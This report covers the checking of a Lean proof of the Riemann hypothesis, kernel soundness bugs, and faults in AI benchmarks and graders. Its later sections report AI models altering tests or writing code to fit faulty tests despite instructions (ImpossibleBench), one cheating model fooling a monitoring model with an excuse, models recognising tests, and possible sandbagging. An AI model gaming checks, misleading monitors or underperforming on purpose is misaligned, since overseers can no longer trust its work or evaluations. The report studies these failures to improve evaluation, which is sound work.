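The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof on 21 November, the day after its release, using four criteria from Buzzard's post. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried out many of the checks and logged them in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The procedure went as follows:

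1. **Vet the statement.** Experts had already examined Mathlib's definition. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning.
2. **Compile the code.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which would have exposed an altered definition.
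3. **Match the theorem to the statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with the vetted statement and found them identical.
4. **Check the exported proof.** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

The third step guards against code that proves an easier theorem under a famous name. The fourth uses an export, a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists the proof's contents as plain data. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could interfere with the kernel, but an export contains nothing to run.

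Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. The checks are quick enough for outsiders to repeat. con-leche accepted the export's 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, ran out of steps on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Neither result counted against the proof, but someone had to know that a checker that returns no verdict has not rejected the proof.

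Claude helped to produce the proof and wrote con-leche under close human supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks. Claude's work in these roles could conceivably share a blind spot, which makes acceptance by checkers with other authors more valuable. The result also does not depend on trusting Sutherland's setup, since other people compiled the code themselves.

Software did nearly all the work in steps 2 to 4. Step 1 was ready in a day only because people had started it years earlier.

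### Code that proves something else

The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to attract dozens of volunteers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet gone through his questions for many of them.

Buzzard gives two figures for how many of the papers came with Lean code, "around 45%" and 290, which is 40%. The better figure to use is 290, because Buzzard includes in it the roughly 38 papers whose code does not state the main theorem. If he had left them out, the total would be 328, or 45% of the 722 papers, and the two figures would agree. On either count, about one in eight of the papers with Lean code neither states nor proves its main result in that code.

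One such paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself. He suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete. The company had never said that the code covered the main theorems, so the mistake would be the reader's, for assuming that a paper that comes with Lean code has been proved in Lean.

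Three of the 722 papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean catches this kind of mistake, but the retractions are only weak evidence that checking helped. If retractions were unrelated to Lean, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three papers lacked code.

Even code that states the main theorem can differ from the paper. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that many of OpenAI's pairs of paper and code "diverge in subtle or significant ways", though they gave no count.

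In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean. They found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems. They then tested AI systems on both translating the problems into Lean and proving them, giving credit only if the proof matched the English. Correcting the benchmark raised the best score from about 40% to 70%. Researchers had been using miniF2F for years to compare systems, and every accepted proof had been valid for its Lean statement, even when that statement didn't match the English.

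A problem can also change before anyone translates it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions and stated some of them differently in different places. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124, about writing every large enough number as a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. The version it proved allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. Erdős had posed that version in print, but he and three colleagues had also posed a harder one in a 1996 paper, which rules out such small powers. The proof did not settle the harder version.

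Google DeepMind researchers found the same difficulty in answers written in ordinary prose. In a study published in January 2026, they ran Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Experts graded 200 of its answers and judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős evidently meant, while the other 50 correctly solved a misreading of the problem. A perfect proof checker would have accepted faithful formal translations of all 63.

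The highest reported error rate comes from a project by Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reviews that followed. Meta's paper said that the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy looked for an accurate one and reported finding none. Another reviewer, Brian Nugent, found that in algebraic geometry the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' judgements of parts of the project, so they do not give an error rate for all 26 books. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, and those systems had passed statements that a human reader rejected.

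Misstatements also occur outside AI systems and large companies. After checking its own pages, the website Artificial Wasteland reported in *The Footprint Moved* that six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

None of these collections is a random sample, and they count different things. The mismatch was an incomplete formalisation in OpenAI's papers, a faulty translation in miniF2F, and an overstated prose claim on the website. They all fit the share effect, because the formal proofs were valid but people were mistaken about what they proved. None compares the number of misstatements with and without a proof checker, so they cannot show whether that number grows when one is used.

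### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops a singularity in finite time. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI published a long paper and a Lean version of the proof. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, AI agents reached the result after about 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version.

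Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. They begin with a small example that shows how this can happen. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The polynomial p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) is never negative when x is −1 or more. ChatGPT was given a false proof of this, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the argument had "passed Lean" would have concluded that the false proof was right.

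Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement, whether or not it follows the prose argument. An AI system that works until Lean accepts its proof can therefore succeed by repairing a faulty argument or replacing it with another.

Bastounis and colleagues give two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is a lemma that limits the size of one function's derivatives, given limits on the derivatives of another function, F. (A derivative measures how fast something changes, and one can take derivatives repeatedly.) To control m derivatives of the first function, the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires m + 5. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, and a reader cannot use it to justify the paper's. The second example is an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, for which the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the method of proving it.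 The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound depends on two.

They object to treating the Lean code as a check on the written argument. They accept that the code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

The usual reply is that this does not matter for the main result. If the final statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true, even if the Lean proof has nothing in common with the paper. The Lean proof used only m + 5 derivatives, so the theorem did not need the stronger lemma. Avigad and colleagues, seven experienced users of Lean, wrote that there seems to be little doubt about the solution, although they found the prose mostly incomprehensible. Most of the confidence in this result came from the Lean version. By contrast, hardly anyone had doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's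 AI translated its proof into 13 million lines of Lean a few days earlier.

The reply is right about the theorem, but it does not support the paper's intermediate results. A mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has only the written proof to rely on and has to check it in the ordinary way. Mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its conclusion, so these results are a substantial part of what they want from the paper.

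Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation, even with help from a device that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is because a definition may refer to something that does not exist, and finding out whether it exists can be arbitrarily hard. Human translators would face the same obstacle. The result rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on every conceivable text, but it gives little indication of how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics.

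Their example is more useful in practice. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because natural numbers here include 0 and every natural number k equals k + 0. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gives n the value 0. Lean then accepts proofs about n without reporting an error. Mathlib similarly gives the zeta function a value at 1 for convenience, but in that case people noticed and accounted for it in the statement.

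### When the checker is wrong

A certification also relies on the checkers and the logic they implement. Thomas Hales, the mathematician whose guide to Lean appeared in October, starts with the logic, telling colleagues used to set theory that a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner offers some reassurance. Werner showed that they can translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

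Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) strengthened this connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by proving that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be expressed in that language. Anyone who accepts the extended set theory can therefore also accept any statement in that language that Lean's logic proves.

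The program that implements the logic can still contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

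de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean lets users define new types of data, including types nested inside other types. To process a nested definition, the kernel built a simpler auxiliary version, and some parts of the original could disappear on the way. The kernel never checked those parts. Someone could therefore put an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, so the trick required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. After Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of the exploit on 28 July, the developers had a fix within an hour.

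The false disproof also passed nanoda, the main external checker. nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and the disproof used an expression that both checkers wrongly accepted. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the report on Lean, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

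Separating the proof from the code that built it would not have helped either. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the bug could be exploited even with comparator, one of the tools that later matched the Riemann theorem to its statement. A bug that the developers had fixed six days earlier was less serious because it could be exploited only when a malicious program ran alongside the kernel.

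Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He blamed Lean's design for putting complicated features inside the kernel, whereas other systems build them outside it from simpler rules. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Researchers had gone looking for these bugs, so they do not contradict Paulson's account of the past, but they show that a second checker can stop a false proof.

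Con-leche, one of the two verified checkers in the Riemann certification, has a formal proof that whatever it accepts makes sense in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind found in the official kernel. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), this guarantee still depends on the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. Con-ron repeats the same checking in Rust, so a compiler bug would have to affect both checkers to go unnoticed. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so con-leche still relies partly on that kernel.

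Another false proof, this time of Fermat's Last Theorem, avoided the kernel's checks by adding an assumption. Lean has an option that runs a calculation as compiled code and assumes the answer is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition correctly returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction.

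The kernel was working correctly, and anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen an extra one recording that the proof relied on the compiler. The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, but his list of axioms shows that the proof did not depend on the bug.

People had deliberately searched for most of these bugs, often with help from AI systems. More worryingly, an AI system told to prove a difficult theorem might search for a bug by itself, as an easier way to make Lean accept its answer. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts arranged to look that way. This is one expert's experience rather than a systematic search, but he works on the checkers that such an agent would have to exploit.

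## Automated tests and safety evaluations of AI systems

AI agents often exploit checkers that are weaker than Lean's kernel. Most of the work AI systems do has no formal statement for a kernel to check, so developers rely on graders. A grader is a model of what people want, simplified so that a computer can apply it. It can err by rejecting work that people would accept or by passing work that they would not.

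### Tests written for one solution

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a set of programming problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem is a reported fault that somebody has since fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the AI has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that everything else still works.

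The tests were written for the original fix, so grading relies on the assumption that any correct fix will pass them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* acknowledged in 2024 that this was often false, because many tests were too specific and many reports too vague. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI programming.

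OpenAI checked again in 2026. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Finding | Share of the 138 | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the problem leaves open | 35.5% | 49 | The tests call a function by a name that the report never mentions |
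| Tests demand extra features | 18.8% | 26 | The original change fixed three faults, but the problem describes only one |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 | |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 | |

The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the sample but about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so the true share for the whole benchmark may be higher.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the problem description did not name, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then tested three companies' models for memorised answers. For some problems, each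 model could reproduce the original fix or the problem's exact wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its identification number alone.

Unfair tests therefore lowered the scores and memorised answers raised them, and nobody could tell from a single percentage how large each effect was. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

The audit was a poor way to find tests that were too easy, because it started from problems that o3 often failed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

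### What the maintainers would accept

Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches (proposed changes) written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) treats that figure as the best score anyone could expect, so an AI model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. About half of the patches that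 passed would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke something else, so the tests had missed errors they were meant to catch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. METR thinks better instructions and a chance to revise would solve many of these problems, since human contributors usually get comments and try again. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the results are better evidence about the grader than about what AI can do now.

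METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch wrongly rejected in only one problem. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected patches were correct. Tests that could reject a correct fix may still reject mostly incorrect ones. With only 27 problems, the true rate of wrongful rejection could also be as high as about 19%.

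Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists criteria for a good solution and marks some as blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The maintainer looks for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and for unfair criteria by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference one and checking whether it fails.

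Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks. At the benchmark's release, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth of the eight models listed. Because the tasks also changed, these drops do not measure the effect of the stricter criteria alone.

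In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted. Reviewers often found unusual cases that the accepted change mishandled, and in one project an AI agent found a security flaw. Any benchmark that uses the accepted change as the correct answer will contain such mistakes.

FrontierCode probably reflects what maintainers want better than borrowed tests do, but it adds its own assumptions. In one task, the AI has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. The concern is sensible, but the task description does not state it, and another engineer might call the criterion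 too strict. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so one maintainer's blockers are unlikely to match everyone's.

Lu and colleagues also claim an 81% improvement in accuracy. They describe this in one place as fewer wrong passes than SWE-bench Pro, a rival benchmark, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. The company keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes the claim harder for outsiders to check.

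### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark for "reasoning" or "harmlessness" depends partly on what its designers think the word means, whereas programmers can run code and see what it does. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

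Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

A benchmark may be sound even if its article gives no evidence that it is, so the 53% does not estimate how many benchmarks are sound. The experts' judgements also varied. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

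Zhu and colleagues focused on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Their checklist separates two assumptions. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

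One of the clearest faults was in τ-bench, which tests agents that handle customer requests. In its airline section, the agent can change a bookings database but has to follow the airline's rules. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes it if the database is unchanged at the end, even if the agent did nothing at all.

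The grader therefore assumes that an agent that changed nothing must have understood the rules. But an agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged. It passes every impossible task and fails the rest:

0.38 × 100% + 0.62 × 0% = 38%

A working agent based on the model GPT-4o scored 35%, which is less than the agent that did nothing.

The fault also makes other scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 50 out of 100 such tasks. It might have passed all 38 impossible tasks and 12 of the 62 possible ones, or none of the impossible tasks and 50 of the possible ones. Its success rate on the possible tasks could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The designers could have found the problem by running an agent that did nothing, and could have reduced it by reporting the two kinds of task separately.

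Other faults resemble those in the engineering cases. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the shape of the data, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since they all used a wildcard in the field that later caused the crash. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks stopped working because real websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which understated one agent's performance in that section by 28 points. As with the worn brake in Jackson's lift, the specification no longer matched the world because the world had changed.

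### Systems that adapt to the grader

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily AI models exploit a faulty grader. It takes 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming exercises, and changes their tests to contradict the written descriptions. Each problem has one version with a single wrong answer in its tests and another with two tests that contradict each other. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so a model that obeyed would pass none of the problems.

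GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with a wrong answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a wrong answer. Some models changed the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code to suit the tests instead of the description.

When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate on the altered SWE-bench problems dropped almost to zero. The AI models therefore had not passed by chance, which supports the prediction that optimisers find gaps in a model more often than chance would. However, the researchers had planted these gaps where the AI models could see them, so the experiment does not show how often an AI model will find a fault that nobody planted.

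Small changes to the task had large effects on GPT-5, as its results on problems with contradictory tests show:

| Problems | Change | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Stricter instructions | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | A way to stop and hand the problem to a person | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions for LiveCodeBench told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, but doing both was impossible. A model that chose the tests was not clearly disobeying, so I would give more weight to results under the strict instructions. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with GPT-5.

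Zhong and colleagues then used two Claude models to look for cheating in records of the work. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case the cheating model had written that it was keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitoring model accepted the excuse.

On the SWE-bench problems, more capable models generally cheated more. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable, so greater ability need not lead to more cheating. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for current models.

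Developers train AI systems on graded tasks and choose between versions by their scores, so behaviour that a grader wrongly rewards can become more common, much as an optimiser fills a design with a pattern that its model overrates. Structural engineers rarely face this problem, because a finished bridge does not adapt to its load model. If an engineer forgets a load case, a safety factor may cover the omission. A higher pass mark for an AI system offers less protection, because the system can reach it by exploiting the same fault more often.

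### From the test to deployment

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before deciding how to release them. To draw a conclusion about deployment from such a test, they need at least three further assumptions:

1. The model behaves in deployment as it did in the test.
2. The model worked at full effort.
3. The set-up was as described.

The first assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is in a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%, just as a finer mesh gave the same wrong answer for the beam whose ends were modelled incorrectly.

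In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in a 2025 study that used different records.

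Li and colleagues also found a hidden assumption in earlier studies, which had mixed real-use records from several AI models as if it made no difference which model had produced them. But all the judges thought that Claude Opus 4.5's records looked the most like real use. The source of a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements, enough to change the ranking of the models being tested.

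*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), smaller models react mainly to a few telltale words, while those approaching 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reason more about the situation. Testers could remove telltale words fairly easily, but making the whole situation realistic is harder.

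A model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily think about it unprompted or behave differently, but there is some evidence that models do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. They also cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested changed models' behaviour on safety tests. Test results could be wrong in either direction, because a model might behave well if it thinks someone is watching, or badly if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

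The assumption that a model is trying its best matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. Li and colleagues note that a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. If a model could complete half the tasks in such a test but completes only a tenth, testers who see only the lower figure will have no reason to suspect that it could do better.

Errors in setting up a test can make a model look more capable than it is. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A setup error had given them extra starting access. Every run had this advantage, so the success rate cannot show how much it helped. The institute disclosed the error and said that the result still supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking abilities.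 Zhu and colleagues found a smaller fault of this kind in CVE-Bench, another test of hacking ability. Correcting it reduced the agents' success rates by 10%.

In tests for dangerous abilities, overestimating what a model can do is usually safer than underestimating it, because an overestimate leads to extra precautions. Testers underestimate a model when they make too little effort to elicit the ability, and they can also do so when the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

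### How quickly people correct graders

A more optimistic view is that faults in graders matter less than faults in structures because people correct them soon after they are made public. Sleipner's owners had to build a new base, while a benchmark's developers can change a few lines of code and rescore the old answers.

Several corrections support this view. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes faults that agents had exploited in one version of that benchmark, and the Center published a corrected version. Newer benchmarks also use the checklist from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new test of AI research ability, in which one separate agent scores the work and another looks for cheating.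 The paper identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main remaining gap.

In 2024 OpenAI set out to remove problems with over-specific tests and vague descriptions from SWE-bench, but in 2026 it found many more of both. Companies had used the benchmark to report their progress during the 18 months in between. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

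By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests that were too weak, but in others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

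OpenAI argues that such faults are now easier to find because AI agents can inspect every task in detail. That should speed up corrections, but the agents were less likely than the engineers to notice weak tests. The agents named weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

People also have more reason to investigate a failure than a pass. A developer whose model fails a test unfairly will want to know why, and OpenAI's first audit began with problems that its own model had failed. In a safety evaluation, however, the more dangerous mistake is usually to pass an unsafe model, and this may go unnoticed until after release. Correcting individual tests will not stop models from recognising when they are being tested, which newer models do better than older ones.

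## Which engineering remedies have carried over to AI

Engineers have several ways of catching false assumptions, from rough hand calculations to confidential reporting schemes. People who check AI systems have borrowed or reinvented many of them. Researchers have measured the errors that some of the AI versions catch, but others are in use without that measurement. A few of the engineers' methods have not really carried over.

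### Independent checks on different assumptions

A second calculation can expose a wrong assumption only if it does not make the same one. A hand calculation often avoids this because it is too crude to reuse the details of the computer model. In *Time to reflect*, MacLeod checks the Sleipner platform by hand, treating a 1 m deep strip of the tricell wall as a simple beam under 67 m of water, which exerts a pressure of about 670 kN per square metre. With the 5 m span that NAFEMS used in its simplified version, each end of the strip would carry 670 × 5 ÷ 2, or about 1,700 kN. MacLeod found that the shear force was three times what the wall was allowed to carry.

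He also wants reviewers to ask whether the chosen rules cover the structure. Ronan Point was a London tower block built from precast concrete panels, and its partial collapse in 1968 killed four people. Its designers followed a code of practice written mainly for concrete cast on site, which did not cover the connections between panels. A checker who repeated their calculations from the same code would have approved them.

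MacLeod lists seven major failures, from the Tay Bridge in 1879 to a ferry walkway at Ramsgate in 1994, and attributes none to arithmetic errors. But he chose the cases himself, and he published the Sleipner calculation when it was already known which wall had cracked. Neither the list nor the calculation shows how many errors such a review would catch in ordinary work.

Software engineers have tested independence more rigorously. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are unrelated in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked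 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which applies 15 geometric conditions to radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

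| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more would fail together if failures were unrelated | About 126 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail together | 1,255 | 429 |

(The figure of 126 comes from the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list for each program.)

About half of the students' faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults involved students from both universities. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such faults.

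The AI agents' most common mistake was also geometric. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the problem. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agent systems.

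Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. An ambiguity they found in how to compare angles fits that explanation, but the circle mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults they examined came from a flaw in their specification.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds. The average AI-written program failed on 387 of the million tests, and the average group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests and the worst group on 419. A vote eliminates a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share. Knight and Leveson similarly warned that their result did not make N-version programming useless, only less reliable than the theory had predicted. Voting also cannot reveal a requirement missing from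 the specification, because all the programs follow the same one.

Developers now often have one AI model judge another's work, and these judges share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some agreement is expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies. An AI judge also accepted wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

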